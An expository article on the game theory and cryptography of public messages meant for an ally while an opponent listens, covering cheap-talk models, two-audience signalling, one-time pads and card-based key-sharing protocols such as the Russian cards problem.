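# Signalling to Allies While Opponents Listen: The Game Theory of Coded and Ambiguous Messages

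## The problem and the basic ideas of signalling

A speaker sometimes has to inform a friend in words that an opponent also hears. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, models this with three parties. The *sender* knows something and wants to inform the *ally* while keeping the *opponent* uninformed, or at least unable to act. A *public message* is one that reaches both listeners in the same form. Work on the problem comes from economics, linguistics, political science and cryptography, and more recently from research on neural networks.

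In the first days of June 1944, the BBC broadcast the opening lines of Paul Verlaine's poem "Chanson d'automne" to occupied France in two instalments. Anyone with a radio could hear them, including German intelligence. According to Patrick West in *The Spectator*, the first instalment meant that the Allied invasion would come within two weeks, and the second meant that it would come within 48 hours and that the Resistance should begin its sabotage. The history website D-Day Overlord, in *Were the BBC messages really announcing the Normandy landings?*, rejects the famous claim that the messages announced the landing. It says that each message carried an order for one group of resistance fighters, such as to destroy a bridge or expect a parachute drop. No group knew the meaning of another group's messages, so a captured code would reveal little, and some messages were decoys to waste German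 analysts' time.

On either account, everyone heard the same verses, but only some listeners could use them. Here the ally could learn or do more than the opponent because of a meaning agreed in advance, which the resistance group knew and the Germans were not supposed to know. This protection was imperfect, since according to West some senior Germans knew what the Verlaine lines meant.

The BBC hid what its messages meant but not that they were coded, and German listeners knew they were. Other senders leave the meaning fairly plain but hide that they intended it. If an official remarks to a contractor at a crowded dinner that the ministry remembers its friends, the official is probably asking for something, but a rival at the table cannot prove it. This protection is called deniability. A sender may also need to hide that a secret message exists, as in the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons's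 prisoners' problem, where two accomplices in separate cells must agree on an escape plan through notes that a warden reads and passes on only if they look innocent. An unbreakable cipher would have worked for the BBC but not for the prisoners, because the warden would stop any note that looked like a cipher.

### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

The simplest models have a sender and one listener, the *receiver*, but no opponent. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) sets out their standard form. The sender has a *type*, which is private information such as the true state of the world. The receiver does not know the type but starts with a *prior belief*, a probability for each possible type. The sender learns the type and chooses a message. The receiver hears the message and chooses an action, and the game ends with both receiving their payoffs.

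The prior is *common knowledge*: both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The endlessness matters because players with only a long, finite chain of such knowledge can rationally act quite differently from players with common knowledge.

On hearing a message *m*, the receiver revises the prior by Bayes' rule:

P(type *t*, given *m*) = P(*t*) × P(*m*, given *t*) ÷ P(*m*)

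In words, a type becomes more probable if it sends this message more often than the average type does. To calculate this, the receiver must know how often each type sends each message, and the usual solution concept assumes that it does. Wolitzky (2024) defines this concept, *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, by three conditions in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides. First, each type of sender sends a message that is best for that type, given how the receiver will respond. Second, the receiver's response to each message is best, given the receiver's beliefs. Third, those beliefs follow Bayes' rule after every message that some type sends. After a message that no type sends, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, so the receiver may believe anything.

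Messages can persuade in different ways. In the economist Michael Spence's model of the job market, able workers buy education to show employers that they are able. This works because less able workers would need more effort to get the same education, so they do not find it worthwhile. Such a message is a *costly signal*. *Cheap talk* is free to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified. A third kind of message is a verifiable claim. For example, a pianist can prove a certain level of skill by playing but, as Sobel notes, cannot prove that this level is their best.

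Cheap talk can be useful even though the words have no direct effect on payoffs. The listener's reaction does affect payoffs, so a speaker who would suffer from the listener's mistake has no reason to cause one. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call it a verbal confusion to conclude that such talk must be worthless because lying carries no direct penalty.

### One example with two states

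In their example, a worker, Sally, has either high or low ability, and an employer, Rayco, thinks each is equally likely. Rayco must give Sally either a demanding or an undemanding job. Each cell below gives Sally's payoff first, then Rayco's.

| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally and Rayco both want her to have the job that suits her. In one equilibrium she states her ability truthfully and Rayco believes her. This is a *separating equilibrium*, in which different types send different messages, so the receiver learns the type. The words are arbitrary. Farrell and Rabin point out that Sally could just as well say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, so long as Rayco understands the language. This is already a code, but it hides nothing from Rayco, who knows in equilibrium which type says what,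 or from an opponent who knows as much as Rayco.

The same game has a *pooling equilibrium*, in which every type sends the same message, or messages unrelated to type, and the receiver learns nothing. In cheap talk this is also called *babbling*. If Rayco ignores whatever Sally says, she has no reason to make her message depend on her type, and if it doesn't, Rayco is right to ignore it. Rayco then gives her the undemanding job, which has the higher expected payoff for Rayco when both types are equally likely. Babbling is always an equilibrium of a cheap-talk game. Farrell and Rabin think it is absurd in this case, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of words and then ask whether the speaker has a motive to mislead.

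*Partial pooling* lies between the two: a message can tell the listener something about the sender's type without revealing it. Suppose a high-ability Sally always says "high", while a low-ability Sally says "high" half the time and "low" the other half. By Bayes' rule, Rayco's probability of high ability after "high" is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. But the demanding job is better for Rayco only when that probability exceeds three quarters. Rayco therefore assigns the undemanding job after either message. Neither type of Sally can gain by changing what she says, so this is also an equilibrium. The messages change Rayco's beliefs but not its action, which is acceptable to a sender who fears what a listener does more than what the listener knows.

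But if the demanding job pays more and Sally wants it whatever her ability, a low-ability Sally would say whatever got a high-ability Sally the job, so cheap talk cannot change Rayco's decision.

### Crawford and Sobel's model of vague advice

Most speakers fall between those two versions of Sally, agreeing with the listener up to a point. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a speaker can credibly say, and nearly all later work on cheap talk starts from their answer.

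The textbook version runs as follows. The state *t* is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender knows *t*; the receiver does not, and chooses an action *a*. The payoffs are quadratic losses:

- receiver: −(*a* − *t*)²
- sender: −(*a* − *t* − *b*)²

The receiver wants the action to match the state. The sender wants it higher by a fixed amount *b*, the *bias*, which both know. For example, an adviser and a minister may agree that a graver threat calls for more military spending, but the adviser always favours spending a little more than the minister does.

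Precise honesty fails here because, if the minister took every report at face value, an adviser who saw *t* would report *t* + *b* and get exactly the spending the adviser wanted. Subtracting a standard discount from every report doesn't help, because the adviser would add it back on. Farrell and Rabin locate the mistake in the assumption that meaningful talk must be precise. If reports can lead the minister to only a few different beliefs, even the smallest available exaggeration may be too big to benefit the adviser.

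In equilibrium, the sender divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and reports only which interval contains the state. The receiver knows only the interval, and so picks its midpoint. A sender whose state falls exactly on a cut-off must be indifferent between the two neighbouring reports. That sender's favourite action, the cut-off plus *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the two intervals were equally long, their midpoints would average to the cut-off itself, which is too low by *b*. Lengthening the upper interval by 4*b* raises its midpoint by 2*b* and the average by *b*, so each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one below it.

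This rule also limits the number of intervals. If there are *N* of them and the shortest has length *d*, their lengths add up to *Nd* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. Since *d* is positive, 2*bN*(*N* − 1) must be less than 1. Two intervals are possible only if the bias *b* is below 1/4, three only if it is below 1/12, and four only if it is below 1/24.

If *b* = 1/20, at most three intervals fit. Their lengths sum to 1, so 3*d* + 12/20 = 1, and the first interval has length *d* = 2/15. Each later interval is 4*b* = 3/15 longer than the one before it.

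| Report | States covered | Length | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "low" | 0 to 2/15 | 2/15 | 1/15 |
| "middle" | 2/15 to 7/15 | 5/15 | 3/10 |
| "high" | 7/15 to 1 | 8/15 | 11/15 |

Suppose the state is 0.45, just under the upper cut-off of about 0.467, and the sender wants an action of 0.50. The honest report, "middle", produces an action of 0.30, which is 0.20 too low. The exaggeration, "high", produces about 0.73, which is 0.23 too high. The sender would like to exaggerate by only 0.05, but no available report does that, so the sender chooses the honest report, which comes closer. This is also why the reports become vaguer towards the top, the direction in which the sender is tempted to lie.

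Besides the equilibrium with three intervals, this bias allows one with two intervals, divided at 2/5, and one with babbling. Both players do better on average with more intervals. The receiver's average loss is about 0.083 under babbling, 0.023 with two intervals and 0.016 with three. The sender's average loss is higher by *b*², or 0.0025, in all three, because the receiver allows for the bias and the sender cannot push the receiver's action upwards on average. The sender gains nothing from the vagueness, and before learning the state would prefer to be able to report it exactly and be believed. Crawford and Sobel take the players' shared preference for more intervals as a reason to focus on the most informative equilibrium.

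So the imprecision comes from the conflict of interest, and shrinks with it. At a bias of 1/100, seven intervals fit. With no bias the sender can state *t* exactly, and at a bias of 1/4 or more the messages convey no information. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but they repaired it, and the theorem is correct. The result does depend on the state being continuous. Wolitzky shows that when there are only a few possible states and the bias is small, the sender may be fully honest again, because it can no longer exaggerate slightly. If the only states were 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, a sender with a bias of 1/20 would tell the truth, because claiming the next state up would overshoot badly.

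This model includes only a sender and a receiver. An eavesdropper who knew the equilibrium and heard "middle" would learn that the state lies between 2/15 and 7/15, which is all the receiver learns. The vagueness keeps detail from the receiver but gives no protection against anyone else. The model also cannot explain why a sender would be vague with an ally who wants exactly what the sender wants, because the bias between them is zero and the sender could tell the ally everything in private.

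A sender's reason for using coded or ambiguous messages with an ally must lie with whoever else is listening. Wolitzky describes two limiting cases. With common interests, a fully revealing equilibrium exists. With strictly opposed interests, where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both players the same payoffs as babbling, in which messages carry no information. A sender who could speak to an ally and an opponent separately would tell the ally the truth and the opponent nothing useful. In public, the sender must use the same words for both. Models such as the one in *How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) include this constraint by adding a second receiver.

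## One public message, two audiences

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, built the simplest model of a sender who must use the same words for two listeners. The world is in one of two states. Only the sender knows which, but everyone knows that state 1 has probability π. The sender makes a cheap-talk claim about the state, and each listener then chooses action 1 or action 2. Farrell and Gibbons call the listeners Q and R; here, Q is the ally and R is the opponent.

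Each listener wants to choose the action whose number matches the state. The ally earns *x*₁ for matching state 1 and *x*₂ for matching state 2. The opponent earns *y*₁ and *y*₂ in the same way, and a wrong action earns nothing. All four payoffs are positive, so both listeners always want to know the state. Neither listener's payoff depends on what the other does.

The sender's payoff is the sum of a part from each listener:

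| State | Ally right | Ally wrong | Opponent right | Opponent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *v*₁ | 0 | *w*₁ | 0 |
| 2 | *v*₂ | 0 | *w*₂ | 0 |

The zeros are only a baseline. *v*₁ measures how much better off the sender is in state 1 if the ally acts correctly rather than wrongly. The sender wants a listener to act correctly in a state where the number is positive and wrongly where it is negative. A pure ally has two positive numbers and a pure opponent two negative ones, but a listener can also have one of each. If *v*₁ is positive and *v*₂ negative, the sender wants that listener to choose action 1 whatever the state.

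### When the truth is credible

Suppose the listeners believe what the sender says. If the sender is alone with the ally in state 1, the truth earns *v*₁ and a lie earns 0. In state 2 the truth earns *v*₂ and a lie again earns 0. In public a single claim moves both listeners, so the truth in state 1 earns *v*₁ + *w*₁, while a lie misleads everyone and earns 0. A separating equilibrium exists when the sender has no reason to lie in either state:

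- alone with the ally: *v*₁ ≥ 0 and *v*₂ ≥ 0
- alone with the opponent: *w*₁ ≥ 0 and *w*₂ ≥ 0
- in public: *v*₁ + *w*₁ ≥ 0 and *v*₂ + *w*₂ ≥ 0

A sender who would be honest with each listener in private would therefore also be honest in public, because the sum of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. A sender who is honest in public might still lie to one of the listeners in private, because a large positive number can outweigh a small negative one. A pooling equilibrium exists in every case.

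Take an ally with *v* = (3, 3), meaning the sender gains 3 in either state if the ally acts correctly, and compare two opponents.

| Opponent | Truth in public earns | Lie in public earns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = (−2, −2) | 1 | 0 | Both listeners learn the state |
| *w* = (−4, −4) | −1 | 0 | Neither listener learns anything |

Against the weaker opponent, the sender still tells the truth, because it loses 2 when the opponent learns the state but gains 3 when the ally does. Against the stronger opponent, the sender would lie in both states if the listeners believed its messages. If they instead took each message to mean its opposite, the sender would switch to the literal truth and mislead them again. If no player randomises, the only equilibrium is pooling, in which the sender sends the same message in both states and the ally learns nothing, even though it wants exactly what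 the sender wants.

The sender would do better with a private line to the ally against either opponent. Suppose the states are equally likely, so that an uninformed listener is right half the time. With a private line, the sender earns 3 from the ally and loses, on average, 1 to the weaker opponent or 2 to the stronger one. The sender's total is therefore 2 against the weaker opponent and 1 against the stronger one, compared with 1 and −0.5 when the message is public.

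In this model, the opponent learns exactly what the ally learns, because both start from the same prior and hear the same message. The sender can choose how much to reveal but can't reveal it to the ally alone. A secret shared only by the sender and the ally would change this, but the model does not include one.

An opponent can silence the sender even if only one state is dangerous. With *w* = (−4, 2), the sender would be glad to inform everybody in state 2, where the total is 5, but not in state 1, where it is −1. Speaking up only in state 2 would still reveal state 1, because with only two states the listeners would take silence as proof of it.

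### Five cases

Farrell and Gibbons sort the combinations into five cases by where a separating equilibrium exists. The numbers in the last column are examples.

| Case | First listener alone | Second listener alone | In public | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | No | No | No | *v* = (3, −1), *w* = (3, −1) |
| Full communication | Yes | Yes | Yes | *v* = (3, 3), *w* = (2, 2) |
| One-sided discipline | Yes | No | Yes | *v* = (3, 3), *w* = (−2, −2) |
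| Subversion | Yes | No | No | *v* = (3, 3), *w* = (−4, −4) |
| Mutual discipline | No | No | Yes | *v* = (3, −1), *w* = (−1, 3) |

Full communication needs no explanation. No communication occurs when, for example, a job applicant wants every employer to think well of them whatever the truth, so employers learn nothing from the applicant's claims.

One-sided discipline and subversion differ only in which listener matters more. Farrell and Gibbons describe a firm whose statements reach both investors and a rival considering entering its industry. They suppose that the firm could be honest if only investors were listening, but would always try to discourage the rival. If the firm cares more about investors, their presence keeps it honest, and the rival learns something the firm could not have credibly told it in private. If the firm cares more about keeping the rival out, the rival's presence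 destroys the firm's credibility with investors. Farrell and Gibbons give letters of recommendation as another example of subversion, because the writer may be less honest if the subject will read the letter. They also suggest that negotiations between heads of state might lose all real content if every statement were public.

When a sender speaks publicly to both audiences, the opponent can benefit from the ally's presence (one-sided discipline), or the ally can lose out because of the opponent's presence (subversion). An outsider who sees only that a sender has stopped saying anything useful in public therefore cannot conclude that the sender has fallen out with the ally.

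Mutual discipline is the least intuitive case. With *v* = (3, −1) and *w* = (−1, 3), the sender always wants action 1 from the first listener and action 2 from the second. Each listener is therefore an ally in one state and an opponent in the other. In private, the sender would tell the first listener that the state was 1 and the second that it was 2, whatever the truth, and neither would believe it. In public, the sender must make the same claim to both. Telling the truth earns the sender 3 − 1 = 2 in either state and lying earns 0, so the public claim is credible. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that wants bond-raters to think its profits are high and a union to think they are low. Because these temptations pull in opposite directions, the firm's public statements may be believable.

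These predictions are specific enough for Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, to have tested the model in the laboratory.

### When the sender would rather say nothing

A sender who can be honest in public may still prefer not to be. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss who has decided which of two employees to promote but wants both to stay. Each employee can take another job, and prefers to stay only if she will be promoted.

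Suppose the first employee gets the promotion in state 1 and the second gets it in state 2, and each state has probability 1/2. An employee gains 3 by staying if she is promoted and 1 by leaving if she is not. Without information, staying is worth 1.5 on average and leaving 0.5, so both stay. The boss gains 3 by keeping the employee who will be promoted and loses 1 if the other leaves. The boss's payoffs are therefore *v* = (3, −1) and *w* = (−1, 3), the same as in mutual discipline.

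An honest public announcement is credible, but the loser leaves, so the boss earns 2. If the boss says nothing, nobody leaves and the boss earns 3 in either state. The boss therefore prefers to stay silent, both before and after making the decision.

This happens because, when the employees don't know the state, the first acts as if she knew it was 1 and the second as if she knew it was 2. Farrell and Gibbons call such a game *incoherent*, though they add that the listeners are not irrational. The listeners differ in which mistake they most want to avoid. In the example, the first employee stays if the probability of state 1 is above 1/4 and the second stays if it is below 3/4, so the game is incoherent between those values.

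In a *coherent* game, uninformed listeners either both act as if the state were 1 or both act as if it were 2. The sender then gains nothing from silence, because silence would produce one of these two pairs of actions, and an honest sender can bring about either pair by choosing what to claim. In the incoherent game, silence produces a pair of actions that no believable claim could produce.

A game with an ally and an opponent can also be incoherent. In the earlier example with *v* = (3, 3) and *w* = (−2, −2), honesty earns the sender 1. Suppose now that state 1 has probability 0.7. The ally minds both mistakes equally, so it chooses action 1 when uninformed. The opponent gains three times as much from being right in state 2 as in state 1, so it chooses action 2 when uninformed. If the sender says nothing, the ally is right and the opponent wrong 70 percent of the time, and the reverse is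 true the other 30 percent. The sender's average payoff is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5, which is better than honesty.

But the sender may be unable to keep quiet. In state 2, silence earns −2, while convincing everyone of the truth would earn 1. The sender could therefore say, "You did not expect me to reveal anything, but the state is 2, and I would have no reason to tell you this if it were false." The listeners ought to believe this, because in state 1 the same speech would reduce the sender's payoff from 3 to 0. Once they expect such a speech in state 2, they take silence to mean state 1, and the sender is back to earning 1 in both states.

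Farrell had called an unexpected message of this kind a neologism, and a pooling equilibrium that no neologism can upset is *neologism-proof*. Farrell and Gibbons show that in coherent games where honesty is possible, pooling almost never survives this test, so they expect the sender to speak. The boss's silence does survive it, because the boss earns more from silence in both states. Farrell and Gibbons add that such a boss might avoid public statements while talking freely to each employee in private, where everyone knows that reassurances mean nothing.

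### When the sender can prove the claim

The results so far concern cheap talk. Koessler (2008), in *Lobbying with two audiences*, lets the sender make certifiable statements, which listeners can check. Mutual discipline then disappears, and its opposite, which Koessler calls *mutual subversion*, becomes possible. In that case, the sender reveals everything to each listener in private but not in public.

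A listener who knows that the sender could have proved good news treats a lack of proof as bad news. In the promotion example, an employee alone with the boss would take silence to mean that the other employee had got the job. The boss would therefore show proof to the winner, and the loser would infer the result from the boss's silence. Since private communication is already credible in this case, speaking publicly adds no credibility. With these payoffs, proof fails in private only when the sender wants to mislead the listener in both states, and addressing two such listeners together does not help.

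Mutual subversion arises if we keep the same employees but suppose the boss gains only 1 by keeping the winner and loses 3 if the loser leaves, so that *v* = (1, −3) and *w* = (−3, 1). In private, each employee treats silence as bad news, as before, so both learn the result and the boss ends up with 1 − 3 = −2. In public, the employees hear the same silence and must draw the same conclusion from it, so they cannot both conclude that the other got the job. If they take silence to leave the question open, both stay and the boss earns 1. If they take it as a sign of one particular result, the boss earns 0 by staying silent when the other result is true. Both payoffs beat −2, so full disclosure breaks down in public.

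Koessler stresses this requirement of a common belief and finds that under mutual subversion the sender is always better off communicating in public. In cheap talk, by contrast, a second listener could prevent communication that would have benefited the sender. Here the second listener gives the sender an excuse for silence that neither listener would accept if it were the only one.

Mutual subversion can occur even when the speaker cannot prove their claims. Farrell and Gibbons noted that with three states, a message may reveal one state and pool the other two, which blurs the line between discipline and subversion. McLean (2008) analyses this case in a master's thesis, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*. In one example, an organiser seeks money for one of three projects. One sponsor loves the first project, accepts the second and would obstruct the third. The other sponsor has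 the reverse preferences. In private, the organiser can credibly tell each sponsor when their favourite project is going ahead, and otherwise stays vague. In public, announcing either favourite would please one sponsor but provoke the other into obstruction that outweighs the first sponsor's help. For some prior beliefs, the organiser cannot credibly say anything in public.

### Adding private messages

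A sender who can speak to people separately finds it easier to tell them different things, which gives each listener more reason to be suspicious. Whether being able to speak separately helps the sender depends on what the sender needs from the audience.

*Persuading part of an audience* (2019) describes a sender who needs to persuade only some listeners, and who gains credibility with them by telling the others the truth. Suppose a politician needs two votes out of three for a plan. Voters will support it if they think it is at least 50 percent likely to be good, but initially they think the probability is only 40 percent. If the plan is good, the politician privately tells all three voters so. If it is bad, the politician tells two randomly chosen voters that it is good and admits the truth to the third. A voter who hears "good" then calculates the probability as 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3),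 or 50 percent, and votes in favour, so the politician always wins. This would not work in public, because all the voters would hear the same claim whether it was true or false.

The trick depends on the third vote being worthless. In *Going Public*, Du, Li and Xu (2026) study a committee whose members sometimes vote at random, so every vote is worth having. A chair who wants a proposal to pass and can message members privately then has no reason to tell any of them the truth. The chair sends each member whatever message is most persuasive, so members learn only that the chair has made the proposal. Public messages do at least as well for the chair. When payoffs are linear in the state, they can do strictly better only if the chair has two "conflicting allies", members who each share some of the chair's interests but conflict with each other. The chair can win the trust of one by publicly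 siding with that member.

Farrell and Gibbons's two-state model gives little scope for mixing public and private talk, so Goltsman and Pavlov moved the problem into Crawford and Sobel's setting, where the state lies between 0 and 1 and messages can be more or less precise. The sender wants both listeners' actions to equal the state, while each listener wants an action that differs from the state by that listener's own bias. In private, the sender talks to each listener as if the other did not exist, but in public, a sender who cares equally about both talks as if to a single listener with the average of their biases.

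If the ally is unbiased and the opponent has a bias of 1/2, the sender can credibly tell the ally the exact state in private but can tell the opponent nothing. The average bias is 1/4, so no public message conveys anything, which is another case of subversion. If the opponent's bias falls to 0.4, the average is 0.2, and the sender can credibly announce whether the state is above or below 0.9. The ally learns less than it would in private, and the opponent learns more. If the two listeners instead have biases of −1/2 and 1/2, the average is zero, and the sender can credibly state the exact truth in public, even though private talk with either listener would convey nothing.

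Goltsman and Pavlov's main result is that a sender can do better by combining public and private messages than by using either kind alone. In one example, the ally wants the same action as the sender, and the opponent wants an action 1/4 higher. The sender first announces publicly whether the state is above about 0.73, then privately tells the ally the exact state only if the announcement was "high". The sender's average loss is 0.129, compared with 0.135 using only public messages and 0.146 using only private ones.

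Although the sender and the ally want the same thing, leaving the ally uninformed after "low" is useful because it keeps the public announcement honest. The sender always wants the opponent to think the state is low. If the ally were going to hear the exact state anyway, the sender could falsely say "low" without hurting itself, so the opponent would ignore the announcement. When the ally has only the public announcement, a false "low" misleads the ally too, which hurts the sender.

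A public message can be an action, such as holding a meeting. Goltsman and Pavlov give the example of a firm that can meet privately with its lender but not with its many shareholders, who can see when a meeting takes place. In their calculation, both audiences have a bias of 1/4, so purely public or purely private talk would convey nothing. The firm calls a meeting only if the state is extreme, below about 0.02 or above about 0.93, and tells the lender which. A firm in the middle of the range would like the lender to think the state was low, but it would have to call a meeting to say so, and the shareholders would then infer that the state was probably high. These two effects cancel out, so the firm has no reason to lie. The lender learns more than the shareholders only because the firm can speak to the lender alone.

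## Secret codes when the opponent knows the method

In Farrell and Gibbons's model, the opponent learns whatever the ally learns. A code agreed in advance prevents this as long as the opponent does not know the code, but methods leak. Cryptographers therefore follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the opponent knows exactly how the sender and the ally communicate. Swanson and Stinson (2018) explain in *Combinatorial Solutions Providing Improved Security for the Generalized Russian Cards Problem* that a method is too hard to keep secret for security to depend on it. Game theorists make a similar assumption, that in an equilibrium every player knows the others' strategies.

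### Why the opponent can copy the ally

Fischer, Paterson and Rackoff (1990), in *Secret Bit Transmission Using a Random Deal of Cards*, study how a sender, Alice, can tell an ally, Bob, the smallest possible secret, a single bit (0 or 1). The opponent, Eve, hears everything they say, knows their procedure and has unlimited computing power. The procedure succeeds only if Bob always learns the bit and the conversation leaves Eve's chance of guessing it unchanged.

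If the ally has no information that the opponent lacks, no procedure can succeed. Suppose the ally works out the bit by a fixed rule. The opponent knows the rule and has heard the same messages, so the opponent can apply it and get the same answer.

The ally might try to keep the secret from the opponent by flipping coins in private and letting the results guide what he says and how he interprets the sender's replies. The opponent can't see the coins, but can go through every possible sequence of flips and discard those that would have made the ally say something different from what he said. All the remaining sequences must lead the ally to the same answer. The sender can't see the coins either and would have said the same things in each case, so if two sequences led to different answers, the ally would be wrong in one of them, and the procedure is supposed never to fail. The opponent can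 therefore use any remaining sequence to work out the secret.

The coins don't help because only the ally knows how they fell. The sender has to know the secret too.

### A shared secret bit

Suppose the sender and the ally share a *key*, a random bit *r* that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and that the opponent does not know. To send the secret bit *s*, the sender announces 0 if *s* and *r* are the same and 1 if they differ. In symbols, the public message is *m* = *s* ⊕ *r*.

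| Secret bit *s* | Key *r* | Public message *m* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The ally reverses the calculation. If he hears 1 and knows the key is 1, he can work out that the secret is 0. The opponent hears the same 1 but does not know which of the two middle rows applies. Suppose the opponent believed beforehand that there was a 0.7 probability that the secret was 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability after hearing 1 is 0.7 × 0.5 ÷ (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5), which is still 0.7.

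The public message therefore lets the ally, but not the opponent, learn which of the two states holds. No message could do this in Farrell and Gibbons's model. In their cases of subversion, the opponent's presence would otherwise keep the sender from revealing anything, but one shared secret bit lets the sender tell the ally the truth. The opponent still has to guess, so the sender does as well as with a private message. The sender has no reason to lie, because a lie would mislead the ally without changing the opponent's beliefs.

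Cryptographers call this key a *one-time pad* because it is safe to use only once. If the sender uses the same *r* for two secrets, the opponent can compare the two public messages to learn whether the secrets match. An opponent who later discovers one secret can then work out the other.

The key can also have more than two possible values. If it is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, the sender can add it to the secret and announce the remainder after dividing by 3. With a key of 2 and a secret of 1, the message is 0. All three messages are equally likely whatever the secret is, so the opponent again learns nothing about it.

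### Making a key in public

A sender and an ally who have never agreed on a key can sometimes create one while the opponent listens. To do this, they need related private information. Cards provide it because each player sees only their own hand, but everyone knows that no card is in two hands. Fischer and colleagues give the following procedure.

1. The sender picks at random one card that she holds and one that she does not, and announces the pair in increasing order, so that the order gives nothing away.
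2. If the ally holds one of the two cards, he says so, and the pair provides the key. The key is 0 if the sender holds the lower card and 1 if she holds the higher.
3. If the ally holds neither, the opponent must have the card that the sender lacks. The sender says which card was hers, everyone sets both cards aside, and the sender tries again with what is left.

In a deck of four cards, the sender holds 1 and 3, the ally holds 2 and the opponent holds 4. The sender picks 3 from her own hand and 2 from outside it, and announces "2 and 3". The ally has the 2 and accepts. Both now know that the sender holds the higher card, so the key is 1. The opponent knows that the sender has one of these cards and the ally has the other. To work out who has which, the opponent must consider every deal in which the opponent holds the 4.

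| Sender's hand | Ally's card | Chance that the sender proposes 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 |

The last chance is zero because the sender always names one card that she does not hold. The opponent now knows that the sender holds the 1 but has learned nothing about the key, because the first two deals are equally likely and give opposite keys. If the secret bit is 1, the sender now announces 0, and only the ally can interpret it.

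Now suppose the sender picks 3 and 4. The ally holds neither and rejects the pair. The sender reveals that the 3 was hers, which the opponent, who holds the 4, has already worked out. With the 3 and 4 out of play, the sender has the 1, the ally has the 2, and the opponent has nothing. The sender proposes "1 and 2", which the ally must accept. The sender has the lower card, so the key is 0. The opponent knows that the sender and the ally have one of these cards each but can't tell who has which, because the sender was equally likely to propose "3 and 4" whether she held the 1 or the 2.

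The sender and the opponent each lose a card with every rejection, so the procedure works if the opponent runs out first. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the numbers of cards that the sender, the ally and the opponent hold. Fischer and colleagues prove that the sender and the ally can always succeed if each has at least one card and *a* + *b* ≥ *c* + 2, provided that whichever of them has more cards makes the next proposal. If the opponent still has a card, this condition means that the sender and the ally have at least three between them, so the one proposing has at least two and will still have a card after a rejection. The four-card deck exactly meets the condition, since 2 + 1 = 1 + 2.

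With one card each, the condition fails. Winkler's *Cryptological Techniques in Bidding and Defence*, a 1981 series in *Bridge Magazine*, describes this case with a king, a queen and a knave. A player with the king guesses that the ally has the queen and says, "I hold either the king or queen." If the ally has the queen, the ally says that he does too, and they have a key. But half the time the ally has the knave, and they have no cards left for another try.

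Fischer and colleagues prove that no cleverer procedure would always work with three cards. If the opponent is to learn nothing, the same conversation must be possible when the secret is 0 and when it is 1. Suppose the sender has their hand from the first case and the ally has theirs from the second. Each acts only on their own cards and what they have heard, so they would hold the same conversation again, and the ally would conclude that the secret was 1 when it was 0. The procedure never fails, so this combination must be impossible, which means that the two hands share a card.

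By counting such combinations, Fischer and colleagues show that at least half of all conceivable pairs of hands must be impossible deals. With a three-card deck and one card each, only three of the nine conceivable pairs are impossible, because the sender and the ally would have the same card. With the four-card deck, exactly half are impossible.

The two results leave many deals uncovered. In bridge, for example, each partnership has 26 of the 52 cards, so the simple condition fails, but the impossibility proof doesn't apply either. Fischer and colleagues also show that the sender and the ally can share a secret when each holds any fixed share of the cards, however small, if the deck is large enough. They start with groups of cards that each contain one of the sender's, one of the ally's and some of the opponent's, and shrink them until a pair remains. Most of these procedures need a conversation,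 but Andrew Berman found one that needs only a single public message, for a deal of five cards to the sender, four to the ally and one to the opponent.

### Hiding every card and giving nothing away

A stricter task is to let the ally learn the sender's entire hand. This is the Russian cards problem, named after its appearance at the Moscow Mathematics Olympiad in 2000. Cordón-Franco, van Ditmarsch and colleagues trace it to the nineteenth-century mathematician Thomas Kirkman in *A geometric protocol for cryptography with cards* (2018). The sender and the ally each receive three cards from a deck numbered 0 to 6, and the opponent receives the remaining one. The sender and the ally must tell each other their hands in public without the opponent learning who holds any of those six cards.

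Suppose the sender holds cards 0, 1 and 2 (written 012), the ally holds 345 and the opponent holds 6. *The case of the hidden hand* (van Ditmarsch, 2004) analyses a solution in which the sender says, "My hand is one of 012, 034, 056, 135 or 246." The ally can rule out every hand that contains a 3, 4 or 5, which leaves only 012. He then announces that the opponent has the 6, so the sender can work out the ally's hand too. The opponent can rule out only 056 and 246. Each card from 0 to 5 appears in at least one of the three remaining hands and is missing from at least one, so the opponent cannot be sure who holds any of them.

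Such an announcement is harder to find than it looks, because the opponent can consider why the sender chose it. Van Ditmarsch gives the example of a sender with 012 who says, "I have 0 or 1." The opponent holds neither card, so the statement alone doesn't reveal which one the sender has. But a sender with only one of these cards would not have risked saying it, in case the opponent held the other and could work out which card the sender had. The opponent therefore concludes that the sender has both.

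Dropping 246 from the list of five hands also lets the opponent work out the sender's whole hand. A sender with 135 would have been taking a risk, because an opponent with the 0 could have ruled out all the other hands. The opponent can therefore infer that the sender has the 0. A similar argument shows that the sender has the 1, and the only hand with both is 012.

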